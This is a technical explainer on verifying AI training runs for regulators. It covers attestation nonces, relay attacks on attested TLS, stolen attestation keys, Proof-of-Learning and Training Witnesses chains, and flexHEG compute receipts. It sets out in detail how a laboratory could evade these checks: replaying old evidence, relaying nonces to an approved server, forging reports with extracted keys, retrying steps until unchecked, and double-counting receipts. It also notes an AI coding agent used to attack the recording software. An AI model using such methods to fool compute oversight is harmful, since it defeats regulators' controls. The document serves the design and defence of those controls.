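Each outstanding nonce takes up memory, and an attacker could request millions without sending evidence. Tschofenig and colleagues recommend expiry times, a cap on outstanding nonces and a limit on the request rate. In their example, a nonce expires after 600 seconds.

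Some verifiers have failed to compare the nonce in the evidence with the one they issued. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes this flaw in Veraison, an open-source verifier that handles evidence from many kinds of hardware. Veraison issued a nonce for each session and repeated it in the final result, which made it look as though the nonce had been checked. But its code for one kind of TPM (a security chip that signs digests of the software a computer has loaded) checked the signature and the measurements and not the nonce in the evidence, so an old answer passed in a new session.

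Sokolov made the nonce in the evidence available to Veraison's policy rules and added a rule that compared it with the session's nonce. The same answer, byte for byte, then passed in its original session and failed in a new one. Sokolov also read the code for four other kinds of evidence and found the same omission in the other TPM component, while the three components for processor platforms all made the comparison. The tests used a TPM simulated in software, which matters little here because a real chip wouldn't add the missing comparison to the verifier.

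Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor submitted a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for replayed answers, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy rule that makes the comparison. Anyone who operates a verifier can check for this fault by sending it yesterday's answer, which it should reject.

### Fresh answers about a finished run

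Run A ended in March 2026. Suppose that on 7 October the regulator sends a nonce to the server that trained it, and every check succeeds. The regulator then knows that the GPU had approved firmware and an approved driver on that date. If the laboratory had used a modified driver in March and reinstalled the approved one in September, the October checks would still succeed.

RFC 9334 includes a test for old measurements. If the device reports how long ago it took a measurement, the verifier can require

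t(checked) − t(nonce sent) + [t(signed) − t(measured)] < D

If an answer arrives after five seconds and contains a measurement taken 40 days earlier, the measurement's total age is 40 days and five seconds. The 40-day figure comes from the device, so the verifier has to trust the device to report it correctly. The verifier also can't recover a measurement that nobody took in March.

The October answer has to include something made during the run. Tsyrulnikov's receipts do this for model responses by creating a signing key inside the isolated program and including its public half in the hardware's evidence. Applied to run A, the same idea would work like this:

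1. When the run starts in January, the regulator sends a nonce n₁. The training program generates a key pair inside its isolated memory, and the processor signs evidence E containing n₁, the digest of the training program and the new public key.
2. When the run ends in March, the program writes a record R with digests of the data and weights and a total for the compute, and signs it with the private key.
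3. In October the regulator sends a new nonce n₂, and the program signs n₂ together with H(R).

The evidence E connects the key with a particular program, and the March signature connects that key with the record. The October signature shows that the key still exists and that someone is using it to vouch for this record. If the program deleted the key after the run, the regulator would lose the October signature, but could still check E and the signature on R. (Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* prototype also fixes a nonce at the start of its training record.)

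This is a holder-bound certificate in which the holder is a program. The laboratory can't lend out the key, as it could if it kept the key itself, because the key never leaves the isolated memory. All this depends on the program, because if it lets the laboratory write any compute total into R, the hardware will correctly attest to a program that signs false records.

The dates still need separate evidence. Tsyrulnikov warns that hardware evidence captured when a program starts doesn't show when a later event happened. In the example, the nonce shows that the processor signed E after the regulator sent n₁. If the laboratory sends the regulator H(R) in March, the regulator also knows that R existed by then. But if it first discloses R in October, the program could have signed R the day before.

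A security chip can also hold a digest from the run instead of a key. TPM registers don't allow software to overwrite their contents, only to add to them:

new value = H(old value ‖ added digest)

where ‖ joins two strings. Sokolov added the digest of an AI agent's recorded outcome to such a register, and Veraison rejected the evidence when a different outcome replaced it. A training program could add H(R) in March, and later signed reports would contain the resulting value. But restarting the machine resets the register, which makes this a poor way to keep records for months. The value also depends on the order of the additions, not their dates.

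### Relay, and tying an answer to a connection

A server training B can pass the check by forwarding the regulator's nonce to a server running A's approved code, which returns a fresh and correct answer. The usual remedy is to bind the evidence to the connection between the regulator and the server. The isolated program can do this by writing a value unique to that connection into a field of the hardware evidence before the processor signs it.

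TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, provides such values. In its opening handshake, the regulator's computer chooses a secret number a and sends gᵃ, while the server chooses b and sends gᵇ. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper can't. If a relaying machine sits between them with its own secret c, it shares gᵃᶜ with the regulator and gᶜᵇ with the approved server. The approved server's evidence will then contain a digest derived from gᶜᵇ, but the regulator expects one derived from gᵃᶜ, so it rejects the evidence. The general goal, as stated in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026), is that if a client accepts evidence on a connection with secret x, and the server produced that evidence for a connection with secret y, then x must equal y.

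Many designs bind the evidence to the server's public key instead. The machine at the other end of the connection must then sign with the matching private key. This works as long as the private key exists only inside the isolated program, so it fails if the operator supplied the key from outside or a flaw in the program leaked it.

Researchers have tested these designs with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS, which produces evidence before the handshake, and a draft IETF protocol that produces it during the handshake. In both, an attacker could divert a client to a different server. In a February talk, Usama and Peg (2026) added that evidence prepared before the handshake can be replayed.

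The later work concentrates on relay. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, describe seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake, using nonces, the server's public key, an early connection value or combinations of these. None of the seven passed the formal analysis. The draft and Sardar's April slides name five systems:

| System | What the evidence includes | Developers' response |
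|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI service | The handshake's own nonce, according to Sardar in April; a separate attestation nonce and the public key in Meta's updated specification, according to the September draft | The draft's timeline names none |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Attestation nonce and public key | Published advisories in July and August 2026 |
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and public key | Acknowledged the relay problem; published advisories in March and August |
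| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Attestation nonce and public key | Maintainers archived the code in July |
| Privasys | Not given in the draft's list of bindings | Published advisories and moved to attestation after the handshake in September |

Of the five systems, Sardar described only Meta's as lacking freshness, and the updated specification may have addressed that complaint. The September draft still lists Meta's service and Contrast as vulnerable to relay. For Meta, this rests on the researchers' own analysis. Cocos AI's own account of the findings lists its product alongside those of Meta, Edgeless Systems and the consortium, and the other advisories similarly confirm the findings for Contrast and Privasys. The underlying relay paper has passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, but the draft was self-submitted to the IETF, has a campaigning tone, and includes severity scores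 for flaws still under review.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, a company that sells confidential-computing software, accepts the findings but objects to headlines that called the whole technology broken. In its view, the researchers broke particular protocol constructions, not the hardware or remote attestation. The proposed remedy fits this view because it keeps the hardware and changes when it signs. A server that produces evidence after the handshake can include a value derived from the finished connection's secret. Sardar's April slides list no known attacks on this approach, which is encouraging but doesn't prove it secure. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that ties attestation to the current connection without changes to existing applications.

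Connection binding suits a customer who is about to send secrets and wants to know that an approved program will receive them. It is not enough for the regulator, because the laboratory can connect the regulator to the approved server and leave out B's server. Even with a valid binding, the regulator would then be checking the wrong machine. To prevent this, the regulator needs a list of the chips in the data centre, an answer from each one with its device identifier, and some way to confirm that the list is complete. Inspectors could confirm this, but signatures cannot show that no chip was left off the list.

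### A single-use challenge before a key is released

A developer may also want to question a server before trusting it with a model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for developers who hand encrypted weights to customers. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software that may decrypt them, and both the developer and a custodian sign it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains how a customer's server gets the decryption key:

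1. The server's isolated program asks the custodian's key broker for a challenge, a nonce that the broker will accept only once.
2. The program generates a temporary key pair. The processor, and the GPU if the manifest requires it, produce evidence tied to the challenge, the program's measurement and the temporary public key.
3. The broker checks the signatures, freshness and revocation status, and compares the measurement with the manifest's list.
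4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it.

An old answer fails because it responds to a challenge the broker has already used up. Someone who relays another server's answer receives an encrypted key that only the other server can decrypt. Copying the manifest does no harm, since the broker decides which manifest applies and a customer can't substitute a more permissive one.

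The challenge doesn't limit how many servers get the key, because each server can ask for a new challenge. A developer who wanted to allow only ten copies would need the broker to count them. Several brokers would have to share the count, though each could keep track of its own challenges.

The developer can withdraw access later because the program must renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. An offline server can therefore keep running until its next renewal is due. Siddique notes that the reference software can mark the authorisation as lapsed, but this does not prove that a production server has erased anything from memory. An approved program can also export the weights if it includes an export function.

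The public tests so far are evidence that the reference code follows its rules, but there is little public evidence about the system on real hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 checks pass, but they run on synthetic evidence and involve no cryptographic verification of a GPU. Siddique describes them as a self-test, not an independent certification. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE, the developer, says its own trials have also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds.

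### Stolen attestation keys

Every check so far assumes that the signing key is still inside the chip, but physical attacks have extracted attestation keys from confidential-computing hardware. When the regulator sends n, a thief with a stolen key can write a report that contains n, copy in the reference values as if they were measurements, and sign it. The report then meets all three conditions for accepting the GPU. A longer nonce wouldn't help, and neither would connection binding, because the thief can also write the right connection value into the report. Help Net Security makes the same point about WCM, saying that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is authorised or in an attacker's hands.

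The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once someone discovers the theft, but an offline verifier won't receive the revocation. Verifiers can limit the damage by accepting only the devices they expect. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an individual draft that Sardar submitted to the IETF, describes how, without this check, an attacker with the attestation key of any machine in the world could divert a client's connection to a compromised machine. A list of expected devices makes a key stolen from someone else's chip useless, but it doesn't protect against a laboratory that extracts a key from one of its own chips.

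*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a further check to prove that the machine belongs to a particular organisation. The customer can then insist on a trustworthy operator whose premises make physical attacks infeasible, which also counters relay to machines elsewhere. This could work well for a customer renting servers from a large cloud company. It helps a regulator much less, because the organisation under investigation may own the servers and have unlimited time alone with them.

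Records that the regulator already holds are safer. If the laboratory extracts a key in June, it can forge answers from then on and create new records with March dates. But it can't change the digest it sent to the regulator in March for run A's record.

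## Training Witnesses: a record that belongs to one training run

A chip can sign a record of run A, but the signature only shows which program wrote the record. The regulator also wants to know whether the listed data and settings really produced the weights. Since 2021, researchers have worked on records that let a verifier check this. The trainer saves intermediate states of the model, and the verifier reruns a few of the training steps between them.

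### Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model. In their scheme the trainer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step and digests of those examples. The verifier looks at how far the weights moved between checkpoints, picks the largest moves in each pass through the data, and re-executes those stretches. It accepts a stretch if

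d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the result of the re-execution, W is the recorded checkpoint, d measures the distance between them and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding differences between processors.

Attackers can exploit both the tolerance and the predictable choice of stretches. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how one group designed false transcripts that passed the check on the largest updates. It also cites *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) for the finding that a provably secure version would first require solving hard open problems in learning theory.

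Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. A trainer with plenty of time and computing power should still be unable to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights. Their main tool is a random seed computed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ z)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and z is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one bit of one example changes both. This stops a trainer from choosing starting weights close to a finished model, or from inventing examples that push the weights in a convenient direction, because the trainer has to fix the data before knowing what the weights will be.

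Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on, so the verifier also tests each checkpoint on a small sample of the examples that supposedly came just before it. With a 1% sample, this test and the seed check together take about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself. Re-executing suspicious stretches requires additional computation.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (weights). They acknowledge that it can miss small additions of undeclared data, including data that plants a backdoor, and that the seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, later tried an attack that steers the model in a chosen direction while staying within the verifier's limits. It defeated Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data in at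 least one setting each. (The test accompanied a rival system, so an independent repetition would be worth having.)

Jia and colleagues have the trainer encrypt the proof with the verifier's public key, sign it, and then timestamp it or publish it in a public ledger. By preventing replay, they mean that a thief who copies the file can't read it or claim to have published it first. But the laboratory still has the unencrypted proof and can encrypt it again for a second regulator. Proof-of-Training-Data ties the transcript to a dataset, but its seed doesn't refer to a date, a trainer or a verifier, so a copied transcript passes the same tests wherever the laboratory presents it.

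### How Training Witnesses records a run

Full checkpoints take up a lot of space, and re-executing training later requires suitable hardware and access to the data. Liu and Sharma avoid much of this by checking steps while training is still under way. A recording program runs on the trainer's machine and produces a chain of signed records, which they call a witness:

1. The program writes a root record. It contains a nonce, a timestamp, details of the program's version and settings, a digest of the starting weights, a digest of the update function (the code that carries out one training step) and the first of a series of public keys. A long-lived key signs this record.
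2. The program records digests of its own code and of the Python code it depends on.
3. Before each training step, the program records short fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimiser state (numbers that the training algorithm carries over from step to step).
4. The trainer carries out the step, and the program records fingerprints of the resulting weights and optimiser state.
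5. The program decides whether to check the step. It computes a number between 0 and 1 from the nonce, the previous record and the new fingerprints, and re-executes the step if the number is at most p. In the main tests p was 0.01, so the program checked about one step in a hundred.
6. If it re-executes the step, the program runs the declared update function on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the weights and the whole optimiser state with what the trainer produced, and it also compares one weight chosen at random.
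7. The program signs the record and discards the signing key.

The trainer must therefore commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will check it. The draw also depends on everything recorded so far, since each record contains a hash of the one before.

The program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns and hashes the product θQ. This is fast enough to do at every step. When the trainer saves a checkpoint, the program also records a full digest of it, so a verifier who later receives the finished weights can confirm that they belong to the chain.

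The data fingerprints include a hash for every short run of consecutive words or word fragments, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the declared training data. A customer could check, for example, whether it included the questions from a benchmark. The laboratory doesn't have to publish its whole dataset or reveal its training technique for this.

### A chain of three records

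Let uᵢ be the contents of record i, skᵢ the private key that signs it and vkᵢ the matching public key. Writing H for all of the system's hash functions, the complete record is

τᵢ = (uᵢ, H(τᵢ₋₁), vkᵢ₊₁, σᵢ)

with the signature

σᵢ = Sign(skᵢ, H(uᵢ ‖ H(τᵢ₋₁) ‖ vkᵢ₊₁))

The program then derives the next pair of keys from the current private key:

(skᵢ₊₁, vkᵢ₊₁) = KeyGen(H(skᵢ))

Every record thus specifies the key that must sign its successor. For example, suppose run A has only two training steps, and we omit the record of the program's code. The root record τ₀ contains the digest of the starting weights θ₀ and the public key vk₁. Record τ₁ describes the step from θ₀ to θ₁ and contains H(τ₀) and the public key vk₂. Record τ₂ describes the step from θ₁ to θ₂ and contains H(τ₁).

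| What the laboratory does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Moves τ₁ into the chain for run B | The hash in τ₁ matches A's root record instead of B's, and its signature fails under the first key that B's root names |
| Removes τ₁ | τ₂ contains H(τ₁) but now follows τ₀, its signature fails under vk₁, and it starts from θ₁ although the chain has only reached θ₀ |
| Alters the data fingerprint in τ₁ | The signature on τ₁ fails, and H(τ₁) no longer matches the hash in τ₂ |
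| Removes τ₂ | Every remaining link is valid, but θ₂ appears nowhere in the chain |

The last row shows why the verifier needs the finished weights. A shortened chain is still a genuine record of the first part of the run, and the design has no closing record to mark the end. A regulator who received the chain without the weights could believe that run A was much smaller than it was.

The table has no row for copying the entire chain because a copy passes every check. The links tie the records to each other and to one set of weights, but they don't limit where or how often someone presents the chain.

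### What a stolen key would allow

A thief who obtains sk₂ before the program signs τ₂ can write and sign a different second step, name their own public key as vk₃, and continue with as many invented steps as they like. They can also make up the re-execution results, because a later verifier sees only the results that the program recorded.

They can't change τ₀ or τ₁. To change τ₁, they would need sk₁, and calculating sk₁ from sk₂ would require reversing the hash function. Every record uses a new key so that the records made before a theft stay safe.

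This protection depends on the program deleting its old keys. A public key doesn't show whether the matching private key still exists, or whether someone has used it to sign two versions of the same record. A verifier can detect a second version only by comparing it with the first. Liu and Sharma's public website receives each record as training produces it, so it could refuse a second version of any record it already has. A regulator who had stored the digest of τ₂ could also reject the thief's replacement.

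A thief with the long-lived key could do more damage. That key signs root records, so the thief could create entire chains for runs that never took place.

### Test results and the limits of the proof

In tests at 100 million parameters, Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training sequences. The program re-executed only 1% of steps, but it caught the changes almost every time once they were as large as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' statistical test caught added data much less reliably.

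In the largest run, with 2.02 billion parameters, recording added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. A verifier can check a long chain piece by piece without storing all of it, although the chain grows with the size of the model.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Leaving out a negligible term, the chance that a verifier accepts a chain with at least k invalid steps satisfies

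Pr[accept] ≤ (1 − p·g/N)ᵏ

where N is the number of weights and g is one more than the number of columns in the narrowest matrix Q. The factor g/N comes from changes that the fingerprint can't detect. Any such change must alter at least g weights, and the program then has to find one of them by comparing a single weight chosen at random.

For a model with N = 2 × 10⁹, p = 0.01 and an illustrative g = 200, the expression in brackets is 1 − 10⁻⁹. Even with a million invalid steps, the bound is still about 0.999, which is practically no guarantee.

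Most cheating would be much easier to catch, because an ordinary invalid step changes the fingerprint and fails whenever the program checks it. If the program checks each step with probability p, the chance that k invalid steps all escape is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1% and 500 invalid steps, that is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Security therefore depends on how hard it is to find a useful change that leaves the fingerprint the same. Liu and Sharma tried to find one in a 100-million-parameter model by optimising the weights to change its behaviour on chosen text while preserving the fingerprint and its other behaviour. The fingerprint detected all the attempts they report. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one team attacking its own system at a small scale.

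### Obfuscated software on the trainer's machine

The recording program runs on a machine that the trainer controls, so something has to stop the trainer from changing it. In their proof, Liu and Sharma assume a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence of every operation it performs. That would be too slow in practice, so the working system uses white-box cryptography, which hides keys and instructions inside deliberately scrambled software. They assume the trainer cannot copy the code, imitate its behaviour or alter it without invalidating the chain.

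This assumption is hard to meet when the trainer is a well-funded laboratory with unlimited time to study the software. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's own code. It checks for signs of tampering, but the authors describe this protection as best-effort.

They had an AI coding agent based on the model Kimi K3 attack the software. After eight hours, the agent had not produced a false record that passed. They did not commission a full professional security audit, and they don't claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. The test suggests that casual cheating is difficult, which may be enough for an academic leaderboard, but it provides little evidence about whether the software would withstand a determined company or state.

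A laboratory could instead run the recording program in the isolated memory of a confidential-computing server. The regulator would then rely on the hardware and its attestation keys rather than on scrambled code.

### Who supplies the nonce

In the proof, the verifier registers one attempt for each nonce and treats an abandoned run as a failure, but in the working system the recording program generates the nonce itself, so no verifier has to know that a run is happening.

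Without registration, a trainer caught cheating can discard the chain and restart with a new nonce. Liu and Sharma argue that this is impractical because with p = 0.01 it would take 100 full training runs on average. That figure looks too high for a trainer who cheats on few steps. A trainer who falsifies 100 steps escapes every check with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and so needs fewer than three attempts on average. They can also abandon each attempt as soon as a check fails.

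A trainer that can save a complete copy of the machine's state before a step might not have to start again. It could see whether the program selects that step for checking and, if so, restore the copy and try again with a slightly different batch. The program changes its keys as it runs to prevent this kind of search, but restoring the old state would also restore the old keys. A monotonic counter or an outside party's records could prevent this rollback.

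A later reader also learns very little from a nonce from the recording program. A researcher in 2031 who has the chain and weights from run A can use the long-lived public key to confirm offline that the chain is complete up to those weights and that the program signed it, as can any number of other people. But she can't tell whether the laboratory made the record for a regulator, a customer or a leaderboard, or whether it has already used the record to satisfy someone else. If the program took the timestamp from the laboratory's own clock, she can't be sure when the run took place either.

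One training run could produce two records. The nonce determines which steps the program checks but has no effect on the training. Liu and Sharma found that a short run gave identical results with and without their system. The signature equations would not prevent a laboratory from starting two recording sessions with different nonces, training once, and giving both sessions the same weights and data. Anyone who compared both chains with the weights would notice that they described the same model, but two regulators with one chain each would not. This matters when regulators add up the compute of several runs.

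### Registering a run before it starts

A public register could supply the missing information. The laboratory would use it as follows:

1. Before training, the laboratory sends the register its own public key, digests of the starting weights and update function, and the name of the regulator and the purpose of the record.
2. The register generates a nonce and signs it together with these details and the date.
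3. The recording program uses this nonce in the root record, and the laboratory sends the register a digest of that record before training begins.
4. By an agreed deadline, the laboratory submits a digest of the finished chain or reports that it abandoned the run.

The researcher in 2031 could then see which regulator the record was for. If the register issued the nonce on 5 January and received the final digest on 20 March, the program must have made the chain between those dates. The register would also show abandoned runs, which would restore the condition the proof requires. She would need only the signed register entry to check the purpose, but she would need the full register to find other attempts.

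Registration doesn't reveal runs that the laboratory never registers. The register's operator could also backdate entries, so it should publish them in an append-only log like Sigstore's. A second regulator must check the stated purpose and reject a record meant for the first, because the signatures will still be valid.

Su and colleagues already use a similar procedure for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. Before training, the model's owner publishes digests of the starting model and the dataset on a blockchain, along with the training rules, random seeds and number of steps. The contractor then trains the model and publishes digests of the intermediate states and the result. The contractor can't later claim to have trained it under different rules.

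### Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new unpredictable value at regular intervals. Nobody can include a value in a record before the beacon has published it. If the laboratory doesn't want to ask a register for a nonce, it could compute one from the latest beacon value b:

ν = H(b ‖ laboratory ‖ regulator ‖ purpose)

Years later, anyone with an archive of beacon values could recompute ν and confirm all four inputs. This works for many verifiers and for offline ones, and the regulator doesn't have to take part before the run.

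Like a regulator's nonce, the beacon value gives only an earliest date for the root record. The laboratory could still start a record in June with a value from January. To establish a latest date, it has to publish the record's digest or give it to someone else by that date. Beacon values also don't limit the number of attempts, since the laboratory can use as many as it likes.

Zhao and colleagues put the random value into the training itself. They compute the seed from the latest block of a blockchain and the trainer's identity:

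φ = H(previous block ‖ trainer's identity)

The seed sets the order of the training examples, and that order affects the weights. A trainer who prepared a model in advance would therefore have to train it again with the new seed. A laboratory that wanted two records with different seeds would need two separate runs. If a thief copied the model, its seed would still contain the original trainer's identity.

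This ties the work as well as the record to a trainer and a time. However, the verifier relies on reproducing the weights exactly, and different machines may round differently. Zhao and colleagues suggest calculating with high precision and allowing a very small tolerance, but attackers exploited tolerances in Proof-of-Learning.

Beacons can also decide which steps a verifier checks. In Su and colleagues' system, a committee of verifiers computes the seed for its random selection only after the contractor has committed to its results:

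ρ = H("audit" ‖ final model's digest ‖ intermediate states' digest ‖ later random value)

The later value can come from a new block or a beacon, so the contractor can't predict it or change it by restoring an earlier copy of its own machine. Using this value to choose which steps to check would close the loophole in Training Witnesses that lets a trainer retry a step until the program leaves it unchecked. But the trainer would have to keep enough of its intermediate states to re-execute steps once the value arrived.

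The system detected all the attacks in its tests. One test involved fine-tuning a language model with 4 billion parameters, where the system added 14.3% to the computation. It covers only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients, the quantities that tell the training algorithm how to adjust the weights. It also requires most of the committee to be honest.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

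A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For run A, the laboratory could prove, without disclosing its data, that it knows a dataset on which training with update function f turns the weights with digest h₀ into the weights with digest h₁. The proof would cover every step, so the verifier would not need to make random checks or trust software on the laboratory's machine.

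The computation required is still the main obstacle. According to Liu and Sharma, the 2025 system zkDL needs just under a second to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a step for a 2-billion-parameter model would take over three minutes, and a run has many thousands of steps. Zhao and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge methods in machine learning at a factor of at least 1,000. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in the title of a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma class the work as a formal sketch that uses dedicated hardware.

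Faster proofs could still be copied. Most proposals use non-interactive proofs, which are files that anyone can check and anyone can copy. If the statement x contains only h₀, h₁ and a digest of f, a rival can present a copy of the proof π as its own, and the laboratory can show π to any number of regulators, for any purpose.

An interactive proof, in which the verifier sends random challenges and the laboratory answers them, avoids some of this. A recording of the exchange doesn't convince anyone else, because the verifier could have invented both sides of it. But the laboratory would have to repeat the exchange for every verifier, and the researcher in 2031 couldn't check anything.

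To restrict a non-interactive proof, the laboratory has to include the context in the statement:

x = (h₀, H(f), h₁, run number, laboratory's public key, regulator, purpose, nonce)

The proof system must ensure that the proof π fails if anyone changes any part of x, and each verifier must compare the details in x with its own situation. Together, these requirements make the proof verifier-bound. It is also holder-bound if the verifier asks for a fresh signature with the laboratory's key.

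Regenerating such a computationally intensive proof for every regulator would be wasteful. The laboratory could instead generate it once, including only the run number and its own public key. For each regulator, it could then sign a short message containing the proof's digest, the purpose and a new nonce. A rival couldn't produce that signature without the laboratory's private key. The regulator would have to require the signed message, since a rival could still reuse the proof alone.

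Neither arrangement stops the laboratory from using run A twice. It still has the data and the private key, so it can prove the same run to a second regulator with that regulator's name in the statement. Zero knowledge can also make the reuse harder to discover. If the laboratory hides the digests of the weights to protect its secrets, two regulators who compare their proofs may be unable to tell that both concern run A. They would need the proofs to include a marker that stays the same whenever the laboratory uses the run. Designers of electronic cash developed such markers to reveal a coin spent twice.

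## Compute receipts: stopping the same work from being counted twice

Two regulators adding up compute can avoid counting the same work twice by recording which chip did it and when, because each hour of a chip's time can be used only once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would keep the necessary records.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) device holds an AI chip and a simpler "guarantee processor" in one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It signs statements about what it observes, and the enclosure wipes the signing key if someone tries to break in. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can check it for hidden functions.

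A compute receipt is a signed run certificate for a small piece of a run. It records how many operations a device contributed to an intermediate result, such as one part of the weights. Suppose devices A, B and C contribute X, Y and Z operations to a result K. A guarantee processor can combine their receipts into one for X + Y + Z operations, then simplify it to "K took fewer than L operations". The regulator may need only this last statement, which keeps the details private. But each simplification removes information that would reveal a double count. For example, nobody can tell from two receipts for "fewer than 10^25 operations" whether they cover the same work.

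### Counting operations across many chips

The companion technical volume, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, works out the addition in a section titled "Multi-Accelerator FLOP Counting". (An accelerator is an AI chip, and FLOP stands for floating-point operations.) The aim is to catch developers who misdescribe their own work, for example by claiming that 80% of a data centre is answering users' requests when all of it is training one model. The procedure has five steps:

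1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session identifier and sets the session's count to zero.
3. It counts the operations the chip performs.
4. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log, which lists every source that could have influenced the data and the count for each.
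5. The receiving processor adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

For a source s, the last step is

L(s) ← max(L(s), L′(s))

where L is the receiver's log and L′ the one that has just arrived. The total for a result is the sum of L(s) over all sources.

Petrie and Aarne give an example of why the log must record each chip's operations separately. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would return 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Receiving the same log twice doesn't change the total either, because the chip keeps the higher count for each entry and the two counts are equal.

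A session identifier takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so a log with a million sources needs about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this overhead insignificant because chips in a large cluster typically exchange gigabytes at a time. If a chip sends its data as a continuous stream, it sends the log first, and the processor has to add an allowance for operations performed during the transfer.

The totals depend on each guarantee processor counting its own chip's operations correctly. Petrie and Aarne assume it can, using performance counters, the chip's instructions or an estimate from power use. The totals also leave out work that never produced a message, such as failed attempts at generating training data.

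A developer could also evade a compute limit by disguising saved weights as training data. It could stop a run just below the limit, save the weights and feed them into a new session, where the count restarts at zero. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the log record a digest of all data from outside. An auditor could then confirm that the data came from people, or the rules could require a delay before anyone uses it. They estimate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by restarting.

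### When a double count helps the cheat

The log is well suited to enforcing a cap on training compute. A developer who wants to exceed the cap will try to leave work out of the total, since counting work twice would only make the run look larger. Under a cap, preventing double counting therefore mainly protects honest developers from being wrongly flagged for exceeding it.

The incentive reverses when an operator has to account for all its chips. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could prove that it has not trained a forbidden model. The developer would present receipts for everything its data centres did, then show that none of that work went into such a model and that the receipts add up to the data centres' full capacity. They call this compute accounting, a term from Baker and colleagues. A developer could cheat this system by submitting a second copy of a harmless receipt,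 just as the laboratory benefited from showing run A's certificate to two regulators.

| | Cap on one training run | Accounting for every chip |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt is missing | The run looks smaller, which helps a cheat | More time looks unexplained, which hurts a cheat |
| Inspectors count a receipt twice | The run looks larger, which hurts an honest developer | Less time looks unexplained, which helps a cheat |

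Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, split evenly between two sites, and has to account for a 720-hour month. Its capacity is 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours, or 3.6 million per site. At each site it presents receipts for 3.5 million chip-hours. The inspector at each site finds a gap of 0.1 million, or about 3%, which they could easily attribute to idle chips and repairs.

However, receipts for the same 1.0 million chip-hours appear at both sites. The figures are then:

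| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 7.2 |
| Sum of all receipts | 7.0 |
| Distinct work | 6.0 |
| Apparent gap | 0.2 |
| Real gap | 1.2 |

The real gap is a sixth of the operator's capacity. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100 chip during training, 1.2 million chip-hours come to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. An operator who did this every month could exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in the sixth month.

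### A check for overlapping receipts

Petrie and Aarne would attach a signed copy of the detailed log to any result that leaves the system. Someone who later combines two results can see which sources they share and avoid counting those sources twice. This works well for a cap, but the log keeps only the highest count for each session, so it is incomplete when inspectors use it to account for chips.

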